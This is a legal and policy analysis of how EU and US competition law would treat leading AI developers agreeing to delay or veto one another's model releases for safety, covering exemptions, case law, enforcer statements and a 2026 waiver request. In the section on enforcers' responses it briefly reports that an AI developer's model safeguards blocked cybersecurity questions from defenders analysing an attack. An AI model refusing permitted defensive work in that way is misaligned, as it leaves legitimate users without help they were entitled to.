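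## Sustainability agreements and the EU exemption for beneficial agreements

Unlike the Wouters exception, the exemption in Article 101(3) can apply even to restrictions by object, if the developers can prove that their agreement meets all four conditions. Much of the recent guidance on meeting them concerns pollution, wages and animal welfare, areas where companies have also wanted to stop selling products that harmed people who never bought them.

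### What the four developers would have to prove

The agreement must produce a benefit that is objective, concrete and verifiable, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101 of the Treaty* (2023), which explain how it assesses agreements between competitors. Companies that claim to reduce water pollution, for example, must explain how their agreement does so and estimate by how much. The four developers in the hypothetical scheme would have to explain how holding back a model prevents attacks. Their best answer is probably that the delay gives software makers time to repair flaws, which makes products that customers already use safer. If nobody repaired anything in that time, the developers could hardly call the delay technical or economic progress.

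Customers must also receive a fair share of the benefit, which means they end up no worse off as a group. Customers here include companies that build products on the models and those companies' own customers.

To qualify for the exemption, every restriction in an agreement must be indispensable. The European Commission starts from the principle that each company should decide for itself how to pursue a worthy aim, but it accepts that markets sometimes fail. One such failure is the first-mover disadvantage, in which a company pays to introduce a more sustainable product and its competitors then benefit from the demand it created. AI developers fear losing customers if they hold back alone, so they have a reasonable argument that they need some kind of agreement.

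They would still have to justify each part of the agreement. The rivals' vote would be very hard to defend, because an independent panel could apply the same threshold. Withholding a whole model is unnecessary if its developer can reliably disable the dangerous function. The European Commission also considers that making a standard binding on an industry is in principle not indispensable. Companies also cannot claim to need an agreement to do what the law already requires of each of them. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. An agreement to go well beyond the legal minimum has a better chance of being justified.

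Finally, the agreement must not let the parties eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned. This condition applies however large the benefits are, so the developers would have to meet it even with convincing evidence that a veto would prevent a catastrophe. Their 85% share does not automatically rule out an exemption. According to the European Commission, an agreement can cover a whole industry if its members still compete vigorously on at least one important feature, such as price. The four developers would still compete on price and on the models they already sell. But many customers choose a frontier model for its capabilities, and the veto would let rivals decide when a developer may release a more capable one.

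Companies may also eliminate competition for a limited time if this does not affect how they compete afterwards. A 30-day pause for all four developers might qualify. A 30-day block on one of them is harder to defend, because it could use up most of the time its model would have been in the lead, and the blocked developer may not get another chance for some time.

An agreement among only a few AI developers would be easier to defend on competition grounds, but it might achieve nothing. The European Commission gives the example of ten washing machine makers, two of which agree to stop selling polluting models. Customers who want a polluting machine can still buy one from the other eight. AI developers would likewise need most of the industry to join to show that their agreement makes anyone safer, but it would then be harder to show that competition survives.

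### Standards that need no exemption

Developers do not have to prove any of this if their agreement does not restrict competition in the first place. According to the European Commission, an ordinary technical standard generally falls outside Article 101(1) under these conditions:

- All competitors in the affected market can take part in choosing the standard.
- The procedure is transparent, so that outsiders can follow the work.
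- Nobody has to comply.
- Anyone can use the standard on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

A published cyber test that developers may ignore could meet all of these conditions. A standard-setting body that misses one has not necessarily broken the law, but it must examine how the standard affects competition. For instance, giving a single evaluator the exclusive right to certify models may restrict competition. The Commission would accept this for a limited period if the evaluator had to recover large start-up costs and charged reasonable fees. If an association presses outsiders not to sell products that fail its standard, the Commission treats this much more severely, as a restriction by object.

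Sustainability standards come under separate and partly more generous rules. The main difference is that members may promise one another to comply. The European Commission considers such a standard unlikely to harm competition appreciably if it meets six conditions:

1. The procedure is transparent and open to every interested competitor.
2. Companies that stay out have no direct or indirect obligation to comply.
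3. The standard may bind its members, but each remains free to do more.
4. Members exchange only the commercially sensitive information that the standard requires.
5. Everyone has effective and equal access to the standard and its label, including companies that join later.
6. Either the standard does not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, or its members' combined share is at most 20% of any affected market.

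The four developers are far above 20%, so they would have to meet the other half of the last condition. The narrower rule on identity checks for automated attacks might meet it, since most customers would notice no difference. A promise to hold back a better model probably would not, because customers would have to use a worse one.

The six conditions might not apply to the developers' agreement, because the European Commission's definition of a sustainability standard excludes agreements that limit the members' output of the product concerned. The scope of this exclusion is unclear, because in the same paragraph the Commission includes agreements to phase out plastics or coal-fired steelmaking in the definition. Developers could compare removing a dangerous function to removing a polluting ingredient from a product they continue to sell. That comparison works for the identity check, but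 it is much less convincing for a promise to release no model above a certain score, because that promise keeps the product itself off the market.

The Commission treats a system for monitoring compliance as evidence that sustainability is the companies' main aim, which counts in their favor. In an American court, the same system would be evidence of an agreement, so developers that sell in both markets would have to accept that risk or give up some of the European advantage.

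### Whether AI safety counts as sustainability

The European Commission defines sustainable development as using today's resources without compromising the ability of future generations to meet their own needs. Its open-ended list of sustainability objectives covers climate change and pollution, but also human rights, healthy food, animal welfare, and resilient infrastructure and innovation. Protecting hospitals and power grids from AI-assisted attacks could plausibly count as making infrastructure resilient. People who fear that advanced AI could cause human extinction are also worried about future generations.

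The Commission's worked examples are less encouraging, because none involves a product that is dangerous because a customer might use it to attack someone else. They concern oversized cereal boxes, fair-trade fruit, wages in clothing factories, fat in processed food and inefficient washing machines. A rule about cyberattacks on infrastructure could still reasonably count as a sustainability agreement, but the case is weaker for a general agreement to slow AI development, partly because the Commission's list of sustainability goals also includes innovation. Developers could ask the Commission for an informal guidance letter on the question.

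Even if a veto qualified, it could still be a restriction by object. If an agreement's sustainability aim casts reasonable doubt on whether it is harmful by nature, the European Commission will examine its effects instead, unless the companies use that aim to disguise a limit on output or innovation. The Commission wrote this in 2023, three years before *CD Tondela*. The Court's stricter view of legitimate aims prevails if the two conflict, so developers should not rely heavily on the Commission's more generous wording.

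Developers can use Article 101(3) whether or not their agreement concerns sustainability. The Commission's reasoning on benefits to the wider public builds on earlier cases about airlines and payment cards, and nothing in that reasoning limits it to the environment.

### Benefits to people who are not customers

In a decision published in 2000, the Commission exempted an agreement among members of CECED, the European association of household appliance makers, to stop making and importing their least efficient washing machines. The members had more than 95% of the European market. Buyers would pay more for some machines but save on electricity. The Commission also estimated that the benefits to society from avoided pollution were more than seven times the extra purchase cost. It said these environmental benefits would have been enough to give consumers a fair share of the agreement's benefits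 even if individual buyers had saved nothing.

That reasoning would help AI developers considerably, because the benefits of a safer model go mostly to people who do not use it. Under its narrower 2023 Guidelines, however, the European Commission counts collective benefits, meaning benefits to a wider section of society, only to the extent that they reach customers in the affected market. Drivers who buy cleaner fuel also breathe the cleaner air, so their share of that benefit counts. Europeans who buy shirts made from sustainably grown cotton do not usually live near the cotton fields, so the cleaner soil and water there count only to the extent that buyers are willing to pay more for such shirts. Colangelo (2024), a law professor at Roma Tre University, concludes that the Commission cautiously kept its traditional position while considering broader kinds of benefit.

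Blocking a model that could help criminals shut down European payment systems is closer to the fuel example, because the model's users also have bank accounts. If the likely victims were mostly in other parts of the world, it would be closer to the cotton example. Either way, the developers would have to identify the people who benefit and show that the customers' share of the benefit outweighs what they lose.

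The European Commission's Guidelines describe a hypothetical agreement much like CECED's. Manufacturers with almost the whole market agree to phase out the three least efficient classes of washing machine, which make up about 35% of sales. People who would have bought those machines pay at least €40 to €70 more, but the average buyer recovers the difference within one or two years through lower electricity and water bills. The manufacturers had already tried advertising the more efficient machines, without success. The Commission considers the agreement likely to qualify for exemption.

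AI developers could cite this example to show that competitors may jointly withdraw a product, even if they control nearly the whole market. But the washing machine buyers would save money overall through lower bills, in addition to the environmental benefit. A customer who waits for a delayed model gets only a somewhat lower risk of an attack that might never have happened.

### Exemptions for the environment and farming

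Some legislators and enforcers have gone further than the Commission. Since September 2021, Austrian law has treated consumers as receiving a fair share whenever an improvement "significantly contributes to an ecologically sustainable or climate-neutral economy", according to the translation in Cerha Hempel's *The AFCA publishes guidelines on the Austrian sustainability exemption*. Austria explained in a note for the OECD's *Environmental considerations in competition enforcement* (2021) that benefits outside the affected market count. Companies no longer have to show that their customers are fully compensated, but they still have to meet the other conditions. The exemption is of little use to AI developers because it covers only ecological aims and, according to Cerha Hempel, only agreements whose effects are confined to Austria. Frontier developers sell their models across the EU, and a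 national law cannot permit what Article 101 forbids.

EU legislators gave farmers a broader exemption in 2021 by adding Article 210a to the regulation on agricultural markets. Producers may agree on stricter standards than the law requires for the environment, animal welfare or reduced pesticide use. Article 101(1) does not apply to such an agreement if its restrictions are indispensable to achieving the standard, so the producers need not prove that consumers receive a fair share of the benefits. Competition authorities can still intervene to prevent the exclusion of competition. AI developers cannot use Article 210a, but it shows that the EU can exempt an industry's agreements by statute when it considers the aim important enough.

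In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) issued guidance in 2023 with a special rule for climate agreements. Companies can justify these agreements by "the totality of the climate change benefits to all UK consumers", as quoted in Sidley's *UK Competition and Markets Authority Publishes Green Agreements Guidance* (2023), without separating their customers' share from everyone else's. The guidance covers only environmental agreements, whereas the Commission's chapter extends to other social aims, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *UK CMA Publishes Green Agreements Guidance*. During the consultation, Cleary Gottlieb argued for a still wider test, under which the CMA would allow necessary and proportionate agreements that raise prices by less than the social cost they avoid, and would count benefits worldwide.

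The CMA justified its approach by citing the "exceptional nature of the harms posed by climate change", as quoted in Oxera's *Green agreements*. AI developers could make a similar argument about the harms they want to prevent, but their case would be harder to quantify. Climate scientists can estimate the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide, within a wide range, while nobody has a comparable estimate for the release of an AI model. The CMA's *Green agreements guidance* also describes agreements to limit quality or innovation as very likely to be unlawful, which would be another difficulty for a withholding agreement.

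### The Chicken of Tomorrow

Dutch supermarkets, poultry farmers and meat processors agreed to sell only chicken that met a new minimum welfare standard. The birds would live 45 days instead of 40, with 19 to a square meter instead of 21, and would spend more hours in the dark. The supermarkets sold 95% of the chicken meat that Dutch consumers bought. The Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM) assessed the plan in January 2015. *Valuing Sustainability* (Van der Veer, 2015) describes how the ACM reached its conclusion.

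ACM surveyed more than 1,600 consumers online, showing them pairs of products that differed in price and in how the chickens had lived, and asking which they would buy. A person who chose the better-kept chicken at €10 a kilogram over the ordinary one at €8 was willing to pay at least €2 for the difference. From these choices, ACM estimated that consumers were willing to pay an extra 82 cents per kilogram for the plan's benefits, mostly for animal welfare. It estimated that the plan would add €1.46 per kilogram in costs and assumed that consumers would pay all of it. Because this would leave them 64 cents per kilogram worse off, ACM found that the agreement did not qualify for an exemption.

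ACM also doubted that the agreement was indispensable, because supermarkets were already selling more sustainable chicken. Its chairman, Chris Fonteijn, said in ACM's *Industry-wide arrangements for the so-called Chicken of Tomorrow restrict competition* that better information could still achieve a great deal. Van der Veer, an economist at the consultancy RBB Economics, was unconvinced. He wrote that organic chicken was a niche product for people who cared less about price, and that if only one supermarket replaced its cheapest chicken, it could lose many customers. AI developers could make the same argument about safeguards. A few security-minded customers may pay for a more cautious developer's product, but that does not prove the developer can afford to hold back its main product while competitors release theirs.

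Later events supported ACM's view. By 2020, virtually all the chicken in Dutch supermarkets came from birds kept in better conditions than the agreement would have required, according to ACM's *Dutch supermarkets offer chicken meat that is more sustainable*. The companies made this improvement without the agreement, though they might have made it sooner with it. A five-year wait may be acceptable for improving chicken welfare, but it would be far too long for a safeguard against a model that is ready for release.

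Van der Veer worried that the survey method favors causes consumers already know about over equally worthwhile ones they don't. The economist Roman Inderst and his co-authors, who reanalyzed ACM's survey data, argue that an agreement can change social norms, so that people come to value the better product more once everyone buys it. A survey taken beforehand would miss this. A more basic problem for AI is that few subscribers could say what they would pay to reduce the risk of a national cyberattack from 0.3% to 0.2%, whereas shoppers have some idea of what an extra €2 for a kilogram of chicken means to them.

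### A calculation for a delayed model

Suppose the four developers delay a model for two months. Every figure in this example is invented except the EU's population of about 450 million. The model would have had 45 million users in the EU, and each loses €10 worth of better service, so the delay costs users €450 million. An immediate release might help criminals carry out an attack that costs the EU €90 billion, or €200 per resident. Users are a tenth of the population and would bear a tenth of the loss, or €9 billion.

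The expected benefit of the delay is the loss multiplied by the reduction in the probability of the attack. The delay breaks even when this benefit equals the €450 million it costs. To break even, the delay has to reduce the probability by at least 0.5 percentage points if everyone's losses count (€450 million divided by €90 billion), or 5 percentage points if only users' losses count.

| Reduction in the probability of an attack | Expected benefit to everyone | Expected benefit to users | Does the benefit exceed the €450 million cost? |
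|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | €90 million | €9 million | No |
| 1 percentage point | €900 million | €90 million | Only if everyone's losses count |
| 10 percentage points | €9 billion | €900 million | Yes |

Under the 2023 Guidelines, the developers would have to rely on the benefit to users. They could try to enlarge that group, because the European Commission includes indirect customers. If banks, shops and hospitals used the model, most residents could count as indirect customers, and the required reduction might fall close to 0.5 percentage points. But the developers would also have to count what those people lost because of the delay. The Commission also warns that customers and beneficiaries are less likely to overlap substantially when a benefit is spread across a large section of society.

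The probability is even harder to establish than the number of customers. Evaluators can test whether a model breaks into a simulated hospital network, but they cannot observe how many criminals would try to break into a real one, or how many hospitals would repair their software during the two months. One expert might put the reduction in probability at 0.1 percentage points and another at 10, and there are too few past attacks of this kind to show which is right. When figures are unavailable, the European Commission will consider other evidence of a clearly identifiable benefit that is more than marginal, giving particular weight to reports from public authorities and recognized academic organizations. A government laboratory's finding would therefore help the developers more than their own forecast, but it would probably still describe what the model can do rather than how likely an attack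 is.

The calculation also assumes that the delay prevents the attack. If defenders did nothing with the extra time, criminals might attack two months later. A developer outside the scheme could also release a similar model. An even chance of that happening at the start of the delay would halve the expected benefit and double the required reductions to 1 and 10 percentage points.

A larger possible loss lowers the reduction in probability needed to justify a delay. If the attack would cost €9 trillion instead of €90 billion, a reduction of 0.05 percentage points would be enough even if only users' losses counted. A developer that believes its rival's model could cause a catastrophe on that scale could justify almost any delay with a probability too small to check. A competition authority would have good reason to distrust that calculation from companies that would keep their customers as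 long as the rival's model stayed off the market.

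## How enforcers view coordination among leading AI companies

From 2023 to early 2025, competition authorities wrote mainly about who owned the leading AI developers and who controlled the chips, data and computing power that models need. They wrote little about safety agreements between rivals. Such agreements became a matter of public dispute in September 2026, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the US government for an antitrust waiver.

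### What worried the agencies from 2023 to 2025

Caffarra explained in *The Global AI Conundrum for Antitrust Agencies* (2024) that the agencies felt guilty about the previous 20 years, when they had watched a few digital companies become dominant, partly by buying small rivals with regulators' approval. Now the same companies were financing the most successful AI start-ups. Microsoft had put $12 billion into OpenAI by 2023 but had not taken formal control, so it did not have to notify the authorities of a merger.

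| Publication | Worry about ownership and inputs | Nearest worry about agreements between rivals |
|---|---|---|
| FTC staff article on generative AI, June 2023 | A few companies may control data, skilled staff and computing power | None about safety |
| UK CMA reports on foundation models, September 2023 and April 2024 | More than 90 partnerships and investments link the same few large technology companies | None among the three main risks in the 2024 report |
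| French competition authority's opinion, June 2024 | Developers depend on Nvidia's chips and software and on a few cloud providers | Agreements to fix wages or not to hire one another's staff |
| Joint statement by the EU, UK and US agencies, July 2024 | Large companies may extend their existing market power into AI through inputs and partnerships | Algorithms that help competitors share sensitive information or collude |
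| FTC staff report on AI partnerships, January 2025 | Cloud companies gained influence over OpenAI and Anthropic, and access to sensitive information | Exclusive terms between a cloud company and its partner |

No agency objected to or approved of developers agreeing on a safety standard in any of these publications. The agencies were studying a different problem, so their silence does not imply tolerance. One hint appears in the joint statement, where the agencies wrote that they would closely examine any claim that making AI products work together would harm privacy or security. They evidently expected large companies to cite security as a reason for shutting others out, and a small developer that failed to get a certificate from its rivals would complain of much the same thing.

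Enforcers' concerns about ownership stakes in AI developers also apply to a release veto. The FTC's staff studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, and were concerned about what the cloud companies could learn from their partners. A cloud company with a seat on a release committee could learn even more, because it would see test results for unreleased models from companies in which it has no stake.

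Shared ownership could also distort the vote. Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI, according to AI Central, and Google has a stake in Anthropic. If Google and Anthropic both belonged to the hypothetical scheme, their two votes could block an OpenAI model, and Google would gain from the delay both as OpenAI's competitor and as Anthropic's shareholder. An enforcer who had read the FTC's report would probably ask about these ownership ties before the safety threshold.

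### The guidance that American agencies withdrew

While they were studying AI, the US agencies also withdrew much of their advice on how competitors may cooperate. In February 2023 the Justice Department withdrew three policy statements on health care, calling them "overly permissive" about information sharing. The FTC did the same in July. The statements described a "safety zone" in which the agencies would not normally challenge an exchange of information. To qualify, the figures had to be collected by an outside party and be more than three months old. Each published statistic had to combine figures from at least five companies, with none contributing more than a quarter of the total.

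Companies in many other industries had relied on these statements, according to Faegre Drinker's *FTC Joins DOJ and Withdraws Policy Statements Governing Information Exchanges* (2023). The agencies disliked this, and in *Federal Trade Commission Withdraws Healthcare Enforcement Policy Statements*, the FTC complained that employers had used the safety zone to share information about wages and benefits. The withdrawal made little difference to a release agreement among four AI developers, because the safety zone required at least five companies and covered only older data, while test results for an unreleased model are useful only when new.

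The second withdrawal affected AI developers more directly. On December 11, 2024, the Federal Trade Commission voted 3–2 to join the Justice Department in withdrawing the April 2000 Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors. The agencies told companies to consult the statutes and court decisions instead. In their joint statement, published by the Justice Department, they said the guidelines did not reflect later case law, relied on policy statements the agencies had already withdrawn, and risked creating safe harbors with no basis in the statutes. They also said the guidelines did not address new technologies such as AI.

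Stevens & Lee's *DOJ and FTC Withdraw Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors* describes two safety zones that ended when the agencies withdrew the guidelines. One covered collaborations whose members together had no more than 20% of the market. The other covered joint research if at least three independent groups outside the collaboration could do comparable work. Neither applied to agreements that courts condemn per se. With 85% of revenue, the four developers in the hypothetical scheme were far above the 20% limit. The research safety zone might have protected a joint project on safety testing, but it would not have protected a vote on one another's releases. The withdrawal therefore removed protection mainly from modest forms of cooperation, which were already the least risky.

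Andrew Ferguson, then a Republican member of the FTC, voted against withdrawing the guidelines. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), he objected that the agency was acting 40 days before a new president took office. He agreed that the FTC should review its guidance from time to time, and did not defend anything in the guidelines. His colleague Alvaro Bedoya replied, in *Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya* (2024), that the FTC was failing in its duties by leaving up flawed advice that businesses might rely on. Bedoya expected the new administration to write its own guidance.

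After Ferguson became chairman, the two agencies asked the public in February 2026 whether they should issue new guidelines. In the Justice Department's announcement, he said that the earlier guidelines were withdrawn "entirely out of spite and resentment" and that this had left millions of businesses without guidance. The agencies asked about joint licensing, deals that depend on how a company treats its competitors, algorithmic pricing, and sharing of information and data, but their list of examples did not include AI safety.

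The agencies were still working on the update on July 1, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). They had apparently not replaced the old guidelines by mid-November. New guidelines may not protect an agreement to block or delay a release. AI Central reports that the International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, proposed a threshold of 25% of the market for research collaborations. That would be more generous than the old guidelines, but still far too low to cover the leading developers.

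The attorneys general of 11 states and the District of Columbia asked the federal agencies not to make exceptions for particular industries. According to Mondaq's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities For Competitor Collaborations*, they accept that cooperation between rivals can be good for competition and want courts to examine most of it under the rule of reason. But they want the new guidelines to make clear that a restraint accompanying a lawful project is ancillary only if it is also reasonably necessary to the project and at least an important part of it. A more relaxed view at the federal agencies would not bind these states.

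### What Amodei and OpenAI asked for

In his essay of September 12, 2026, Amodei requested a narrow waiver for certain "safety conversations". The Indian Express reported his warning that AI agents might be able to shut down the internet in as little as six months. According to Holland & Knight, he wanted to act now because AI systems were helping to build their successors, which shortened the time between model generations, and safety research was not keeping up. He also argued that the attack on Hugging Face two months earlier had shown that existing safeguards could fail.

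There is a good practical case for a waiver. Engineers who want to warn a competitor about a dangerous training method may have to reveal something about their own unreleased model, and they will probably say too little if their lawyers cannot tell them what is allowed. A sympathetic official could not solve this problem, because customers can still sue, as the four companies' subscribers did.

In a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, Amodei called regulating all American frontier developers the most effective way to slow down, because it would also cover companies unwilling to join a voluntary agreement. Companies that obey such a regulation are not conspiring, so an antitrust waiver would be most useful before one exists.

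It is less clear how much he wanted the waiver to cover. "Safety conversations" could mean warnings about attacks, or discussions about how long to delay the next model. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reads the request as covering talks about joint limits on the pace of development. On October 7, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, a much larger request than permission to talk.

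OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, took a different view, saying the company needed no waiver for its safety discussions with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* cites a Bloomberg report that the talks appeared to concern cooperation on safety rather than an agreement to slow or stop development. Lehane compared the talks to the long-standing cooperation on safety among competing airlines. Airlines can share what they learn from an accident without agreeing to fly less, so the comparison supports talks about accidents and test methods but not a joint delay. Lehane also had little choice but to deny needing a waiver, because the talks had been going on for weeks and admitting that they required one would have been close to admitting that they were illegal.

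### Enforcers and smaller competitors respond

Three days after the essay, Ferguson said at Georgetown University that when companies ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, "all of my alarm bells go off". He did not name Anthropic, stressed that he was giving his personal opinion, and said that President Trump would set AI policy. He thought the companies wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge".

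He objects to combining regulation that makes it expensive to enter an industry with an antitrust exemption for the companies already in it. If entry is expensive, customers can still benefit from competition among the existing companies. If those companies stop competing but entry is cheap, newcomers can take their customers. With both protections, the companies face neither kind of competition. This is a strong argument against a broad exemption that comes with a costly licensing system. It is weaker against permission to share reports of attacks, which leaves every company free to compete on its products.

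Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, was more welcoming. Two days after Ferguson spoke, he said that any frontier laboratory with a concern "would get a meeting", but that none had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. He was considering an update to a 2014 policy statement, in which the Justice Department and the FTC told companies that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break antitrust law. In April his predecessor, Omeed Assefi, said the Division discussed information sharing and collaboration in AI "every single day", as quoted in Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). Assefi was also open to "creative solutions".

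According to a law firm's article on Mondaq, a legal commentary website, the 2014 statement is of limited use as a model. It covers technical information, such as the signs of an attack and ways to stop it. Release dates, investment in training and the pace of innovation are closer to the subjects that competitors are supposed to decide independently. An updated statement could easily permit OpenAI to warn Google about a new method of attack, but permitting the two companies to agree on a launch date would depart from the policy.

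Two former officials also saw no need for an exemption. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC until January 2025, argued that existing law deals with "dangerous, unvetted or defective products". On this view, officials should hold each developer responsible for its own product, and developers do not need to restrain one another. Jonathan Kanter, Woodward's predecessor under President Biden, said that antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security, and that AI companies "do not need to coordinate in order to deliver safe and secure products".

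Kanter and Khan were in charge when the agencies withdrew their guidance on how to collaborate lawfully. They may still be right about the law, but their reassurance is less useful to a company lawyer, who now has to work out from court decisions which collaborations are legitimate. Khan's answer also depends on officials acting in time. A product liability case usually begins after someone has been hurt, whereas Amodei wants to prevent a first accident that might be very large.

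Smaller competitors and critics of the industry suspected the companies' motives. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the proposal the latest attempt by Silicon Valley incumbents to shape regulation. If AI is as important as they say, he wrote, its rules should not come from "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". In October 2025, almost a year before the waiver request, David Sacks, then advising the White House on AI, had accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, in which companies gain control of the rules meant to restrain them. His accusation concerned regulation rather than antitrust.

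The American Conservative adds a financial motive. Leading developers lose money partly because each must keep spending on training to keep up with the others, and an agreed slowdown would let them all spend less without falling behind. The magazine compares the proposal to the industry cartels that the US government encouraged during the Great Depression. It also notes that Hugging Face had to use an open-source model to analyze the July attack because the safeguards on Anthropic's models blocked questions about cybersecurity. An agreement to withhold hacking skills could leave more defenders in that position.

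The savings would be real, and an enforcer would be right to ask about them, though they do not prove that Amodei's fears are insincere. Sincerity alone would not be a sufficient defense in court. The steel conduit makers had to pay damages even though their worries about plastic were genuine.

### Two reasons for opposing an exemption

People who say that developers need no exemption disagree about whether coordination is already lawful. Lehane thinks OpenAI's safety talks are lawful, and David Lawrence, the former Justice Department official, thinks the same even of agreements that restrict output to prevent a catastrophe. Others think that an agreement to slow development is unlawful and should stay that way. Gomez and Ferguson appear to hold this view, though Ferguson has not said how he would judge a particular agreement.

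Much of the disagreement disappears when the question is about a specific act, such as one developer warning another about an attack. Hardly anyone in the debate objects to that, and most believe the law already allows it. If three developers agreed to delay their next models by six months, Lawrence might call the agreement lawful, Kanter would say it was unnecessary, and Amodei would presumably want the government to permit it. Clearer guidance can settle the question about warnings but not the one about delays, because people who understand the law equally well still disagree about whether competitors should have the power to delay models together.

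The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business lobby, asked antitrust experts how the law should treat competing AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. It published the results in *The Bounds of Safety Cooperation* on November 17, 2026. The most common answer was that no exemption is needed but guidance from the agencies would help. The Chamber quotes the experts anonymously and doesn't say how many gave each answer, so the survey is better evidence of the arguments than of how many experts share them.

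Several experts opposed an antitrust exemption without claiming that a slowdown would be legal. One wrote that industries have a long history of using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another preferred that the government regulate AI before harm occurs, and a third thought a standard-setting body might serve the same purpose under existing law. At least one expert was willing to consider a formal exemption, warning that explicit coordination without an exemption or guidance would be a slippery slope.

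In the most useful reply, an expert criticized the idea that existing principles can simply accommodate safety. An agency that approves a slowdown because it prevents accidents has to weigh lost competition against a benefit unrelated to competition. The expert thought *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids this, and that agencies are not qualified to do it. If that is right, guidance can clarify what the law already allows, but only Congress can authorize an agreement that restricts competition for the sake of safety. The expert did not want Congress to do so, because a statute would be hard to change as the technology developed.

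Congress was also reluctant to grant a broad exemption. PYMNTS reports that lawmakers questioned whether the waiver would strengthen the largest companies. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrower exception for sharing information about serious threats. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse" but also proposes a way to organize discussions about safety.

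These statements suggest that a federal case against the four developers over shared threat reports is unlikely. The response to a joint delay is harder to predict, since neither Ferguson nor Woodward has said he would sue over one. Criminal prosecution seems unlikely if the companies announce their agreement and consult the Justice Department first, because prosecutors usually reserve criminal charges for secret price fixing, bid rigging and market division. Developers could still be sued if they refused to coordinate. In November 2026, nonprofits sued to halt AI development.

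The developers would also have to consider how a later administration might treat their agreement. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring criminal charges, and for a continuing conspiracy that period starts only when the conspiracy ends. The next administration could therefore decide whether to prosecute a scheme that began with the quiet approval of the last one. The agencies withdrew the collaboration guidelines in a single day, after more than 24 years in effect under presidents of both parties.

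## Agency letters, government encouragement and state supervision

Companies have tried to use officials' informal approval as an antitrust defense. In the mid-1930s, small American refiners with nowhere to store their gasoline were selling it cheaply, which lowered the market price. The large oil companies each chose one or more of these refiners as "dancing partners" and bought their surplus. When the government prosecuted them, the large companies argued that federal officials had known about the buying and encouraged it. A 1933 recovery statute had exempted industry agreements from antitrust law if the President approved them, but the companies had never obtained that approval for the buying program.

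In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court reinstated the oil companies' criminal convictions. It said the companies would have gained no immunity even if officials had "winked at" their program, because Congress had set one way to get an exemption and the companies had not used it. Otherwise, the Court said, "virtual volunteers" would be making national policy.

This is a problem for Amodei's suggestion that the government could mediate talks between developers. If a federal official chaired a meeting at which four developers agreed to delay their models, the agreement would still be theirs, and the official could not make it lawful without a statute. The official's presence might help the developers in a criminal case, because courts are reluctant to let the government punish people for doing what a responsible official told them was legal. But it would not stop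 a customer from suing them for damages.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its own models for dangerous skills and unintended hacking, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent committee of its board in charge. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices, according to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*. They wrote that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

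Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord is not a law and has no common testing method or government-appointed auditor. It also has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding".

As written, the accord carries little antitrust risk. The signatories declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", and none promised to delay a model or to accept a rival's judgment of one. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord* lists the common deadlines they accepted in early December, which are December 31 for forming the internal team and hiring the auditor, and January 31, 2027 for having minimum standards for internal controls in place. American car makers got into antitrust trouble in 1969 partly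 for allegedly agreeing on when to install pollution controls. But the AI companies' dates appear to be the latest by which each should act, so a company that wants to compete on safety can act earlier.

The regular meetings are riskier, because six companies that discuss standards several times a year will be tempted to discuss which models fail them. If they agreed at a meeting to hold back every model above a cyber threshold, the President's signature on a voluntary accord would not protect them. No statute gives the President power to exempt such an agreement that way, so *Socony-Vacuum* would apply. Nvidia's membership adds another risk, because most frontier developers need its chips. An understanding that Nvidia would not supply companies that failed the group's standards would expose the members to a boycott claim.

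### What an agency letter promises

Companies that want more than encouragement can ask the Justice Department's Antitrust Division for a business review letter. They describe their proposed conduct in writing and supply the relevant documents. The Division may then ask for more information or interview customers and competitors. It reviews only proposed conduct, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind could not use the procedure to clear the safety talks they held last summer, but they could submit a plan for the next stage.

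If the Division is satisfied, it writes that it has no present intention to sue. It may also decline to give a view, or warn that it might sue. A favorable letter covers only the facts the companies disclosed, and the Division can change its mind. But according to its regulations, it has never brought criminal charges over conduct it had cleared after full disclosure. The request and the reply become public when the Division answers, though companies can ask it to keep sensitive documents confidential.

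An ordinary review takes months. In September 2014, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which writes the Wi-Fi standards, asked the Justice Department's Antitrust Division about a new patent policy, and the Division sent a favorable letter about four months later. In 2020, under a different administration, the Division sent a second letter criticizing the way people had used the first. A four-month review is acceptable for a safety body's rules, which will last for years, but too slow for a decision to block a particular model, which may lead the field for only seven weeks.

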